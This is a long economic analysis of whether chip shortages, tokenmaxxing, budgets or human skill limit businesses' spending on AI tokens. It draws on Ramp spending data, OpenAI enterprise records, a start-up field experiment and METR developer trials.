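About half of the latest total falls due after 2030, and only $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30. Even that is slightly more than a year of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, so the company is assuming that revenue will keep growing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that it plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible.

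Anthropic's customers have committed to far less. At the end of June they had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future services, and many of them can reduce their use or leave at short notice. Anthropic offers cheaper tokens to customers who agree to a minimum spend over several years. If businesses feared running out of tokens, they would be eager to reserve them, and Anthropic would hardly need to offer a discount. Unlike most of its customers, Anthropic behaves like a buyer in a shortage, booking chips years ahead and paying extra for those it needs now.

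### Whether a shortage could continue while prices fall

AI companies may cut prices to take customers from one another, even if chips are scarce. A company that did so could serve its new customers with some of the many chips it uses for research. On Kahn's figures, if Anthropic moved a tenth of its research computing to customers, it could spend 40% more on serving them. The shortage would then delay research rather than limit business spending.

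New chips may also have ended a real shortage. Epoch AI estimates that inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, or about 14% a month, and Anthropic gained access to SpaceX's data centres in May. A shortage relieved by new capacity would explain why Anthropic restricted subscribers in April and cut prices in August. In October, though, Ramp's customers bought 29% more tokens, about twice the monthly growth in capacity. Some of those tokens must have come from capacity that had been idle or doing other work, or have needed less computing than earlier ones.

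Microsoft is the main exception. Its cloud sales grew faster once engineers freed up computing, and its high-quality tokens sold for more than expected. Azure serves many very large companies that don't pay for AI through Ramp, so both sets of figures could be right. Supply may still limit spending by Microsoft's largest customers while it no longer limits spending by most firms on Ramp.

The shortage could also be confined to the newest models. In early September Anthropic's effective price was nearly twice OpenAI's, and Roytburg reported that Anthropic's price had not dropped below about 90 cents since June. This could mean that Anthropic had less capacity to spare. But the slow uptake of Fable 5 suggests that its high price was already limiting demand, in which case the constraint was customers' willingness to pay. Sellers have since cut the prices of newer models too. SnipVote's *Ramp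 data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that OpenAI halved the price of GPT-6 and that Anthropic cut the price of Opus 5.5.

A monthly average could still miss a shortage at busy times, because list prices don't rise in the afternoon. Kharazian (2026) found in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that only 6.3% of businesses' weekly token use fell on a Sunday in the third quarter of 2026, down from 9.8% at the end of 2025. If Saturdays are equally quiet, each weekday carries about 17.5% of the week's tokens, nearly three times as much as a Sunday. Other countries add little weekend demand, since most of the world takes the same days off. The best test for a remaining shortage would be how often customers who pay by the token hit their rate limits on weekday afternoons.

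## Whether token counts measure real demand

Estimates of how many tokens businesses want usually start from how many they use, so they can include tokens that businesses didn't need. In early 2026, several large technology companies were pressing their staff to use more tokens, and some employees used them on work that nobody wanted. People in the industry called this "tokenmaxxing".

### The leaderboards

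An employee at Meta built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's Claude models, which ranked the company's 250 heaviest AI users. The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* describes titles such as "Token Legend" and employees who left agents running for hours to raise their totals. Meta removed the leaderboard within days of The Information revealing it in early April. Fortune (2026) reported that the top user accounted for about 281 billion of the 60 trillion tokens staff used in 30 days, or 400 times the average.

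In *The Pulse*, part of his newsletter for software engineers, Gergely Orosz reported that engineers at Meta described massive waste and said people at the top of the ranking produced throwaway work. He calculated that the tokens would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, though he thought Meta might have paid little more than $100 million. The $900 million figure assumes a price of about $15 per million tokens. At the average of $1.15 that Ramp's customers paid in March, the bill would have been about $69 million, so Meta probably wasted much less money than the number of tokens would suggest.

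Other companies gave their staff similar incentives. A fairly new engineer at Microsoft, which also had an internal ranking, told Orosz that, for fear of seeming to use too little AI, they asked it questions the documentation already answered and requested prototypes only to throw them away. Salesforce showed its engineers a minimum expected spend of $170 a month across two coding tools and let them look up what colleagues spent. Many aimed for slightly above the average. Fortune (2026) reported in May that some Amazon employees worried that managers were watching their token counts, although the company had told them the counts would not affect performance reviews.

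Amazon no longer supports its leaderboard, which it said a group of employees had created. Heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* reports that the company now tracks "normalised deployments", a measure of how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code. Shopify started a leaderboard in 2025 and later renamed it a "usage dashboard", keeping the data, so that staff wouldn't compete to top it. Shopify's head of engineering asks the biggest spenders what they are working on, and the company can cut off an employee whose spending jumps within a day, which has caught agents running out of control.

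Wasted tokens still count as demand in the economic sense, because the employer pays for them. But the employee who decides to use them doesn't pay, and the employer may not know what they were for and may stop buying them once a manager checks. A supplier that built data centres to meet this demand would take a considerable risk.

Heavy use may still be worth encouraging. IBM's *What is tokenmaxxing?* explains that companies hoped to make staff more skilled with AI and find valuable uses by having thousands of people experiment. The wasted tokens would then be a training cost, and a firm could buy more tokens because its staff lacked skill. One engineer at Meta suspected that the company also wanted to collect records of staff using AI, which could help train its next coding model.

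Tokenmaxxing is too small to explain most of the world's token use. Exponential View estimated that the world was using about 13,000 trillion tokens a month, and Meta's total was less than half a per cent of that. Volume on OpenRouter also grew more than fivefold between late May and October, after Meta had removed its leaderboard.

It matters more when an analyst treats Meta as a typical company, as Epoch AI did for one of its estimates of software engineers' demand. The average Meta employee used about 700 million tokens in those 30 days. WorkOS, a software company, cites data on 12,000 developers at 200 companies in the first quarter of 2026, in which the median user used about 51 million tokens a month and the 90th percentile about 380 million. Meta's average was nearly twice that 90th percentile, even though many of its employees don't write code.

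### How skill changes the tokens a task needs

People also waste tokens by accident. *The Pragmatic Engineer*, Orosz's newsletter, surveyed more than 900 software engineers and engineering leaders in early 2026. *The impact of AI on software engineers in 2026* (2026) lists mistakes that used up respondents' tokens, such as approaching a problem the wrong way or using AI for a job that a simple script could do. One engineering manager said that new users and power users both reach their limits, for different reasons.

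Suppose two workers need the same answer from a chatbot. One asks a precise question and gets a usable answer in two exchanges, while the other starts with a vague question and needs eight. Each question and each answer is 500 tokens long, and the software resends the whole conversation every time. The first exchange has 500 tokens of input, the second has 1,500 and the third has 2,500. After n exchanges, the total input is 500n² tokens and the total output is 500n. The table uses prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, with and without a 90% discount on resent text.

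| | Two exchanges | Eight exchanges | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 2,000 | 32,000 | 16 |
| Output tokens | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4 |
| All tokens | 3,000 | 36,000 | 12 |
| Cost without the discount | 3.5 cents | 26 cents | 7.4 |
| Cost with the discount | 3.1 cents | 13.4 cents | 4.4 |

The less skilled worker uses twelve times as many tokens to get the same result, so an analyst who counted tokens would conclude that this worker's demand for AI was far higher.

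The workers' time costs much more than the tokens. If each exchange takes three minutes and a minute of staff time costs $1, the task takes $6 of the skilled worker's time and $24 of the other worker's. A task worth $15 is therefore worth doing with AI only for the skilled worker. Training the other worker would cut the token cost of each task and make more tasks worth doing. With the discount, the firm's token bill would rise only if that worker took on more than 4.4 times as many of these tasks.

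The bill could rise much faster if skilled workers moved on to agents. At $5 after the caching discount, the 100-step agent task priced near the start costs as much as about 160 of the skilled worker's short conversations. The Pragmatic Engineer's survey, *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* (2026), supports this possibility. It found that engineers at "staff" level and above, who are among the most senior, were the biggest users of agents. Some of Microsoft's most senior engineers were also in the top five of its token ranking, even though people at their level had generally written little code before.

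This is evidence against the idea that beginners account for most heavy use, but it is limited because the survey covered only readers who chose to answer, and seniority is a rough guide to skill with AI. Experts may also waste tokens, for example by running the best model on trivial work.

### Budgets as a limit

A business can run out of money for tokens even if its staff are skilled and its supplier is willing to sell more. In April Orosz spoke to developers at 15 businesses about rising token bills. Two engineers, one at a large company and one at a start-up, had already told him that their companies' token spending had risen about tenfold in six months.

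That is growth of 47% a month, which would exhaust most annual budgets early. If a finance department sets the year's budget at twelve times January's spending, the money runs out in just under five months at this growth rate. A budget twice as large lasts only about seven weeks longer. An ordinary forecasting error could therefore explain why Uber used up its annual budget in four months.

Companies' next steps are more informative. About half of those Orosz asked let spending rise and began to measure what they got for it. Others restricted spending. A software company with about 2,000 employees cut its costs by 30% by changing the default model. A finance company of similar size had planned a limit of around $100 per user, but people used that up in three to five working days, so it was working on blocking the most expensive models. By late May, Orosz (2026) was reporting in *The Pulse*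 on efforts at mid-sized and large companies to curb spending on agents.

Companies differed widely in what they considered too expensive. A games studio with about 5,000 people had not rolled out the coding agent Claude Code because it thought $200 a month per developer was too much. An e-commerce company with about 2,000 developers had no spending limits and banned the use of models cheaper than Opus 4.7 for coding, since one small error could waste hours of work. Both companies could buy the same tokens, and the studio's developers apparently wanted them, so neither a shortage of computing nor a lack of staff interest explains why the studio bought so few.

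A survey for the data software company Cloudera suggests that cost is now a widespread concern. The polling firm Wakefield Research surveyed 1,500 IT leaders and decision-makers worldwide in September 2026. Kelly (2026), in *‘AI’s price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise’*, reported that 89% had scaled back or redesigned AI plans because of token costs. Cloudera's announcement, as the Chinese trade site CBINEWS carried it, makes a milder claim, counting companies that had limited or redesigned some uses of AI as token consumption rose. A company that moved one chatbot to a cheaper model could truthfully say yes, even if its total spending later rose.

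Among the 525 respondents in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 85% had limited or redesigned uses of AI, but only 25% had paused or cancelled projects over unpredictable costs, according to *Enterprises forced to redesign AI projects due to token costs* (Gibson, 2026). *Rising token costs and governance force AI adoption strategy rethink* (Tredger, 2026) reports that 75% named governance as a barrier and 45% named token and inference costs, so cost was a common problem in this group but apparently not the main one.

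Cloudera also benefits when companies worry about token bills, because it sells software for running AI wherever a company keeps its data, including in the company's own data centres. *Cloudera says open-ended AI spending is over* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Cloudera was expanding its private AI business. In a July survey of at least 500 American decision-makers, EY (2026), which sells advice, similarly found that most were reconsidering their approach because of token costs. Neither survey shows how much less these companies spent.

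### Waste at one firm and unmet demand at another

People who think supply is the limit can accept that Meta wasted tokens, because waste at Meta doesn't give a hospital or a bank the tokens it needs. The waste may have made the shortage worse. Orosz reported in April that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and Anthropic were limiting less profitable individual users to serve businesses, whose spending had grown tenfold in a few months. If some of those businesses were tokenmaxxing, useless work was displacing useful work, and the shortage would have been real but partly caused by bad incentives at the largest customers. OpenAI was not imposing such limits, so some of the affected users could have gone there.

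Some companies wanted their staff to use more tokens. A manager at an American healthcare company with about 500 employees told Orosz that its traffic was growing more than tenfold a year and that AI had let the same team keep up. The company was happy for developers to spend more, and one developer had spent $1,400 in a day. But no company in the accounts Orosz published complained that its supplier had refused to sell it more tokens. The limits they described were self-imposed or, at the healthcare company, came from other teams that couldn't keep pace with the engineers.

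Caps like Uber's, at $1,500 per employee a month, are also evidence against a shortage at the firms that set them, since those firms are turning down tokens at today's price. If that price is high because computing is scarce, more data centres would bring it down, and firms could use more tokens. But if the price halved, an employee who kept using the full allowance would get twice as many tokens and still cost the firm $1,500. If every customer spent up to a cap like this, the price elasticity of demand would be exactly one, and extra capacity would add nothing to spending.

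A finance director who sees that the extra tokens pay for themselves will probably raise the cap, so it is important to know what the tokens produce.

### Measuring useful output per token

Output is easiest to measure when everyone does the same task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the token use of eight frontier models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems with tests that check each solution. Researchers can use this method to compare how many tokens models need per solved problem, but not to judge whether a company gave its agents problems worth solving.

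In *The Token Efficiency Index*, Wong, Das and Dhami (2026) tried to score whole organisations from 0 to 100. Their company, Yasu, sells a dashboard for tracking AI costs. They took 75 developer accounts from a public, opt-in leaderboard and grouped them into 39 organisations, 20 of which had only one account. The score rises with the share of input that comes from the cache and the number of times the organisation reuses each piece of cached text, and falls with the share of tokens that go to expensive models.

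None of these metrics measures output, and wasteful use can improve the caching score. In the chatbot example, resent text makes up 50% of the skilled worker's input and 87.5% of the other worker's. If all the resent text came from the cache, the worker who needed eight attempts would get the better caching score. Wong and colleagues also acknowledge that their index penalises all use of expensive models equally, even for work that needs them. A company could therefore improve its score on the index by using a cheaper model that fails at the task.

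Amazon's new metric is closer to a measure of output. The Miami Herald describes it as a count of AI-assisted code that ships, so developers can't raise their scores by leaving an agent running overnight for no purpose. But they could still do so by shipping more changes than the product needs.

The most informative data come from Jellyfish, which sells software that measures engineering teams' work and supplied the figures that WorkOS cited. Jellyfish matched developers' token spending to their merged pull requests (code changes that a team has accepted). In the first quarter of 2026, the fifth of developers who spent least on tokens spent an average of about $3 and merged 11 pull requests, while the fifth who spent most averaged $1,822 and merged 23. The cost per pull request rose from $0.28 in the lowest fifth to $89.32 in the highest.

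The cost of the extra output matters more to an employer than those averages, which make heavy use look wasteful. The top group spent $1,819 more and completed 12 more pull requests, or about $152 for each extra one. An engineer who costs $200,000 a year and completes 11 pull requests a quarter costs more than $4,500 per pull request. If the tokens caused the difference, even the heaviest users produced their extra pull requests cheaply.

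The tokens probably did not cause all of the increase in pull requests. Developers who were already productive may use more AI, and AI may encourage people to split the same work into more pull requests. An accepted change may also be worth little to the business. Even if the tokens did produce more code, somebody has to check it. At a financial technology company where some developers were spending $500 a day on Claude Code, an engineer told Orosz that productivity had risen but that human code review was now the bottleneck.

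## What organisations lack when they use AI little or badly

Human capability has three parts, and a firm can lack any one of them while having enough of the other two. The first is staff time to direct a model and check its work, which runs short when code review becomes the bottleneck. The second is workers' skill in choosing tasks, instructing a model and judging its output. The third is the organisation's ability to redesign work, open up its data and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Each shortage needs a largely different remedy. For example, a course on writing prompts won't help a worker whose employer doesn't give the model access to the relevant files.

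### Skill, organisation and time

Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, give an example in which only skill was lacking. They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineers, to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how large language models work. Some students could use only the free version of ChatGPT, while the rest could use anything except large language models. The ChatGPT group did better on average in the final exam, but students who were weak at prompting it and checking its answers benefited little or even did worse. Grades and prior knowledge did not predict who benefited.

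Anand and Idan measured this skill by asking students to rate themselves, so the measure may partly reflect confidence. They also did not assign the skill at random. Skill seems to matter less for some tasks. Cruces, Fernandez Meijide and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* that people who used an AI assistant intensively did well on the task however much effort they put in.

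*Adopt-an-AI-Researcher* (2026) describes an energy company where the organisation was the obstacle. Over six weeks, researchers and employees identified 41 possible uses of AI. The state of the company's data, not how often employees had raised a need, determined which uses could start first. Useful applications may also fail to spread in large companies. The University of St. Gallen's *Why most organizations fall short when it comes to AI integration* describes divisions with separate budgets and competing goals, where one department's discovery doesn't easily reach other departments.

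An organisation may lack the staff time to act on what a model produces. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* gives the example of computer security, where a model can search a large codebase for flaws, but people still have to decide which flaws are real, test the patches and install them. If a team can deal with 20 findings a week, it gains little by paying for 200. OpenAI sells a security product for this work and gives no measurements, so the example only illustrates how a firm with skilled staff and good data could sensibly decide not to buy more tokens.

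### What ChatGPT Enterprise records show

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of how companies use AI, is based on OpenAI's own records. It covers organisations that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise between January 2024 and March 2026. ChatGPT Enterprise is the version a company buys and manages centrally. The data include each organisation's weekly counts of messages, active users and output tokens.

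The researchers used narrower samples for more detailed analyses. To compare types of worker, they examined 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organisations six months after adoption, and used a model to sort job titles by role and seniority. They also used software to sort 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations by task. In a separate sample, they linked ChatGPT use at 417 American public companies to the companies' financial accounts, and compared these companies with public companies that had no ChatGPT Enterprise account.

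Three of the five authors work for OpenAI, and OpenAI paid the other two, who are academics, as contractors. The records exclude rival products, personal accounts and the API. Leaving out the API matters most here, because companies pay for it by the token.

Output tokens rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and nearly fourfold among firms that had already adopted by June 2025. Those firms generated all of June's tokens, so they added nearly three times the June total, out of an overall increase of about six times that total. They therefore supplied about half the growth, and firms that joined after June supplied the rest.

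Spending may have grown much less, since a company that pays by the seat can use more tokens at no extra cost.

The companies that adopted were much larger than those that didn't. Their median revenue was $2.3 billion, against $210 million, and they had about seven times as many employees. They had also spent more per employee on research and on "selling, general and administrative" costs, which cover management, marketing and much office work. Chatterji and colleagues totalled this spending as of 2021, before ChatGPT existed, as a rough measure of how much a company had invested in its organisation. They estimate that a company with twice as much accumulated administrative spending per employee was about 1.4 percentage points more likely to adopt.

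People in a wide range of jobs used ChatGPT at these companies. At the average firm, engineers and other technical staff made up about 11% of weekly users, and executives, founders and partners about 9%. Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm. In the Pragmatic Engineer survey, senior engineers were the biggest users of agents. Both findings can be true, because one message to an agent can set off hours of work. The records don't show how many employees in each group never use ChatGPT.

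The fourth finding is that, among firms that chose to buy ChatGPT, workers use it for much the same tasks across major industries. More than half of active users wrote documentation or technical text in a given week, and nearly half sought help with technical digital work. These tasks, along with drafting messages, were among the most common in every major industry.

### Learning, better models or greater need

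Like the growth in a firm's first year on Ramp, the fourfold growth at existing customers could reflect learning, better models or new features.

The timing helps to separate these explanations. Chatterji and colleagues found that use accelerated in early 2026 among all groups of adopters at once, and concluded that something had affected customers broadly. The normal course of learning inside each firm can't explain this, because firms that adopted in early 2024 would have sped up before those that adopted in 2025. A better model or a new feature could explain it, and so could looser usage limits, which would count as extra supply. Knowledge could also have spread to everyone at the same time, for example through the press.

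Agents seem to have had an even more sudden effect. Up to March, ChatGPT and other non-agentic tools generated the overwhelming majority of enterprise output tokens. By June, according to OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026), its agent Codex generated 64% of the combined total. Unless ChatGPT's output fell, the total must have more than doubled in three months. Weekly Codex users in legal departments had grown 108-fold since February, no doubt from a tiny base. Improvement in lawyers' skills alone can't explain that much growth in a few months.

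The evidence on past spending is also ambiguous. It fits the idea that AI needs complementary investment, since a company with good managers and well-kept data can make use of a new tool sooner. But a company with high administrative costs also has many people writing emails and reports, so it has more use for a chatbot. When Chatterji and colleagues excluded technology and other research-heavy industries, the estimate for administrative spending halved and was no longer statistically significant. The estimate for research spending, which was smaller, held up. They tested whether past spending predicted that a company would buy ChatGPT Enterprise, but not how much the company then used it.

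### Heavy users and typical users

Chatterji and colleagues don't report how far the firms that use AI most are ahead of the rest, but OpenAI has published several measures. These compare different groups and count different things, so the increase from 3.5 to 8.3 in the table isn't a trend.

| Published | Heavy users | Compared with | Measure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Workers at the 95th percentile | Median worker | Messages | 6 |
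| Spring 2026 | Firms at the 95th percentile | Typical firms | Tokens generated per worker | 3.5, up from 2 a year earlier |
| August 2026 | Top 10% of firms | Middle 10% of firms | Output tokens per active user | 8.3 in June, up from 2.6 in January |

The December figure comes from OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) and the spring one from its *How frontier firms are pulling ahead*. In the spring data, the number of messages accounted for only 36% of the gap, and the rest came from heavy users getting more output from each message.

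The latest gap between top and typical firms tripled in five months. Company culture and staff skills rarely change that fast, so the arrival of agents is a more likely cause. Differences in capability may still explain which firms took up agents quickly, since an agent needs access to company data and someone to set its permissions. OpenAI reports that 21% of weekly users at the top firms use plugins, which connect agents to a company's data and tools, compared with 9% at typical firms. But OpenAI reselects the top firms each month using the same measure it then compares, so the widening gap doesn't necessarily mean that the same firms are pulling further ahead.

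A less noticed result in *Enterprise signals* is better evidence for the capability view. Typical firms use a similar number of tokens per active user across industries. If these firms were already using ChatGPT as much as their work allowed, a typical software company would probably use far more per user than a typical manufacturer. Most firms seem instead to have settled into the same simple chatbot habits, whatever their business. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Revealed Who's Actually Winning at AI* reported from the December data that 19% of monthly enterprise users had never tried data analysis and 14% had never used a reasoning model.

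OpenAI also offers to show customers how their use compares with that of the top firms. A firm could join the top 10% by wasting tokens, as on Meta's leaderboard, and OpenAI concedes that tokens are an imperfect measure of value.

### Showing start-ups where to use AI

Unlike usage records, an experiment can separate the effect of what a firm knows from the effect of what it needs. In *Mapping AI into Production*, a 2026 field experiment, Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning gave 515 start-ups the same access to AI but showed only some of them how other companies use it.

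The start-ups took part in a three-month online programme for founders. Nielsen reports in *Redesigning Workflows for AI* that the median team had four people and that every start-up received about $25,000 worth of credits and tools, plus three hours of technical training a week. Both groups also attended a weekly one-hour workshop. The control group's workshops covered general business methods, such as how to test an idea on customers, while the other group's covered companies that had reorganised their work around AI.

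One such company, FazeShift, handles customers' unpaid invoices. Clerks normally do this job in eight steps, copying figures between spreadsheets, accounting software and bank websites. A firm could give the clerks a chatbot to draft their emails, but the copying would still limit how fast they work. FazeShift has AI run all eight steps and leaves the exceptions to people.

Start-ups that saw these cases found 8.8 uses for AI on average, 44% more than the control group's 6.1. They completed 12% more tasks and were 18% more likely to win paying customers (about 72% did, against 61%). Their revenue was 1.9 times the control group's. The effect did not depend on whether the founders had a technical background, so founders apparently lacked knowledge of where to use AI rather than how to operate it.

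A shortage of tokens can't explain the control group's results. For a team of four, $25,000 over three months is about $2,000 per person a month. Even if only half of that went to tokens, each person had more to spend on them than employees at the top 10% of firms on Ramp.

The revenue figure needs more caution. The gains were largest among the top tenth of start-ups, which would be about 26 firms if the groups were equal in size, so a few successes could account for much of the average. The start-ups reported their own progress every week, and founders who had just heard about new uses of AI may have been more inclined to list some. *The Mapping Problem*, a blog post by thinkingaides drafted with AI, points out that one of the uses counted was drafting an accelerator application, and that the researchers did not measure the quality of the work.

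It is hard to know whether the result would carry over to established firms. A team of four has no legal department and few old systems, so once the founders see a better way to work, they can adopt it the same week. A manager at an insurer who saw the same case studies might spend a year getting access to the claims data. But an insurer probably has more undiscovered uses for AI than a start-up.

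Neither the paper's abstract nor the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* reports an effect on AI spending. Even if they did, the free credits would make it hard to interpret, because founders use donated tokens more freely than tokens they pay for. If each new use took as many tokens as the old ones, total token use would rise by 44%. The start-ups' demand for outside capital fell by 39.5% and their demand for labour didn't change, but neither result shows whether they would have bought more tokens with their own money.

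### Trials with individual workers

Trials of AI training rarely give trained and untrained staff the same access to AI tools. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues report a randomised trial with 573 consultants, in which one group received ChatGPT and training in how to use it for data science. This group did better than the control group on three tasks outside the consultants' expertise, though not as well as professional data scientists. Because the group received the tool and the training together, the trial can't separate their effects. Afterwards, the trained consultants were no better at answering technical questions without ChatGPT, so a firm that wanted to keep the gain would have to keep paying for the tool.

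Other trials show how much use varies when everyone has access. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) followed workers whose employers gave them Microsoft's Copilot but didn't require them to use it. Weekly use peaked at 55% and settled at about 37%. Some firms offered introductory training, but the researchers could not estimate its effect. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, customer service staff used an AI assistant in only 21.5% of chats on average. Use varied widely between people and rose during the trial.

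Anand and Idan varied guidance separately from access. They randomly chose some of the less knowledgeable students in the ChatGPT group and gave them a map of which topics to study and in what order. This narrowed the spread of results. The groups must have been small. Because the map was a guide to the subject rather than to ChatGPT, the result is better evidence for giving people a clear procedure than for teaching them to write prompts.

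None of these trials could show whether training raises a firm's AI spending. The students used a free product, Copilot costs the same per seat however much a worker uses it, and Alibaba supplied the assistant to its own staff.

### What surveys find about employers

Few workers get much help with AI from their employers. In Google and Ipsos' *The Path to AI Fluency* (2026), 37% of employees said they had received guidance on using AI, and 14% had been offered training. O'Reilly's *Employee AI Use Is Moving Faster Than Training and Governance* (2026) also reports that training lags behind use. Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject, since Google sells AI and O'Reilly sells training. *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace* (Hashim, Kosar and van der Klaauw, 2026), based on a November 2025 survey by the New York Fed, which sells neither, found that many workers consider AI training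 important and that many employers weren't yet providing tools or training.

These surveys are good evidence that training is uncommon, but poor evidence that more of it would raise use. A restaurant with little work for AI, for example, has no reason to train its waiters to use it. The economist Anders Humlum told Reworked that use differs hugely even within workplaces, and that some employers expect workers to use AI. This variation is hard to interpret because employers who encourage AI may also have more work for it.

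MIT Sloan (2026) reported on a healthcare organisation that uses 141 AI applications. Its successful projects differed from its failures in having support that kept medical and other experts involved in the experiments, rather than in their technology. These experts' knowledge is hard to buy ready-made. Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, traced productivity gains from AI to firm-specific knowledge that workers had built up by doing their jobs.

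### The capability argument, premise by premise

To conclude from all this that human capability limits spending on inference, one has to accept four claims:

1. Firms that use AI little have tasks for which it would be worth more than its full cost, including the time to direct and check it.
2. They leave these tasks undone, or do them without AI, because they lack skill, organisation or staff time.
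3. They can't quickly acquire what they lack.
4. If they did acquire it, they would spend more on inference.

The start-up experiment supports the first two claims, at least for small new companies. The control group had tokens, technical training and a strong incentive to find profitable uses, but still missed some that the other group found.

The same experiment raises a problem for the third claim. If an hour of case studies a week can nearly double revenue within three months, the missing knowledge is easy to acquire, and consultants, competitors and the business press should soon spread it. A lack of ideas would then limit spending for a year or two at most. Poor data, unclear responsibility and overworked reviewers take longer to fix. Kim and Koning (2026) found in *AI-Native Firms* that start-ups built around AI were 25% smaller than other start-ups of the same age in the same industry,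 and had fewer layers of management. An established company that needed a similar structure would have to reorganise departments and change people's jobs, which training alone cannot do.

The fourth claim has the least evidence. None of the experiments measured spending, and training raises a firm's bill only if new uses consume more tokens than training saves on existing tasks. That seems likely at a firm that has only tried a chatbot and could move on to agents, but less certain at one that already uses agents wastefully.

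### Whether low use is a mistake

The most serious objection is to the first claim. A firm may use little AI because it has correctly judged that the gains are small. Suppose a model saves an employee 20 minutes on a report, but checking the result takes 15. If the employee writes ten such reports a year and a minute of staff time is worth $1, AI would save the firm $50 a year. It would cost $196 a year at the median spending of $16.32 per employee a month. The firm would be right not to buy it, even if the employee used AI well.

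People who sell advice or training also benefit from the view that organisations lack skill, and AI companies would rather blame their customers' readiness than their own products. In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that the main constraints on organisations were "no longer model performance or tooling". Within months, use accelerated among both old and new customers, which suggests that organisations had good reason to wait for better models or tools.

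The results of the trials with individual workers are consistent with this objection too. Some people who stopped using Copilot after the first weeks may have found it didn't help. Alibaba's staff may have ignored the assistant in most chats because its suggestions were poor or because they already knew the answer. The experiment can show how much the assistant helped in chats where staff chose to use it, but those are probably the chats where it was most useful. To find out whether staff were wrong to ignore it in the others, a researcher would have to encourage a random selection of staff to use it more and see whether their work improved.

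The start-up experiment is the best evidence that organisations can misjudge how much AI to use, because if its revenue result is right, the control group clearly used too little. But these were ambitious young companies in a programme about AI, and a builder or a dental practice may have far fewer valuable uses to discover.

A firm's judgement of AI can also go out of date. A law firm that tested AI in 2025 and found it too unreliable may have been right then, but a firm that repeated the test with an agent in the autumn of 2026 might reach the opposite conclusion. If the first firm hasn't reassessed AI, it lacks current knowledge, even though its staff are no less skilled than before.

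## What productivity measurements show

A firm uses too little AI if another dollar's worth of tokens would bring it more than a dollar. If it could judge this perfectly, it would keep buying until the last token was just worth its price. Productivity gains are therefore evidence of how many tokens businesses would want if price were the only limit.

Most studies measure the average gain from all the AI a worker uses, but a firm deciding whether to buy more needs to know how much the additional use would add. Suppose an employee costs $10,000 a month and AI saves 3% of their time. That time is worth $300, about 18 times what the median paying firm on Ramp spends per employee. But if that spending, about $16, already produces the whole saving, the firm would gain nothing by spending more.

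### How a gain on a task can disappear

Suppose AI halves the time a lawyer needs to draft a contract. If drafting takes up 10% of the lawyer's week, AI saves at most 5% of their working time, and less if they have to check the drafts. The firm benefits only if the lawyer does something valuable with the time saved. If every contract has to wait for the same busy partner to sign it, the firm completes no more contracts than before.

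A firm can also become more productive without becoming more profitable. If rival law firms all draft faster and cut their fees to win clients, the gain goes to their clients. Conversely, a firm that uses AI to write better advertisements may earn more by taking customers from a competitor, which adds nothing to the economy's output.

Economists often forecast AI's effect on the whole economy by multiplying the share of work it affects by the average cost saving on that work. A 15% saving on 5% of work would produce a gain of 0.75%, while a 30% saving on 30% of work would produce a gain of 9%. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two 2024 papers that used this formula, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. The papers reached very different conclusions because they used different inputs. Acemoglu forecast a gain of at most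 0.66% over ten years.

### Trials with software developers

A well-known experiment on AI and productivity found that AI slowed software developers down. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited 16 developers, who listed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI.

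In one trial, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. These developers knew their code very well and worked to strict standards, so they stood to gain less from AI than a newcomer would. Only 44% had previously used Cursor, the main tool in the trial.

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new developers took 4% less. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second, so both estimates are consistent with no effect.

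METR considers these results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

Holding back tasks can have a large effect on the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would take two hours each without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three, cutting the total by 27.5%, from 20 hours to 14.5. If the developer submits only the seven, the measured saving will be 5%. The first trial may have had the same problem on a smaller scale. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant described holding back important or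 daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI.

Agents have made measurement even harder, because a developer who works on something else while an agent runs can't easily say how long the task took. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, tasks that the researchers set, and trials in which each developer uses AI for every task or for none.

Time saved can also be a poor guide to value, and a survey that METR (2026) published in May asked about the two separately. With AI, a developer might build a tool in one hour instead of ten. If the tool is worth only two hours of the developer's time, they would never have built it without AI. They worked ten times as fast but gained the equivalent of only one hour, because the tool was worth two hours and took one to build.

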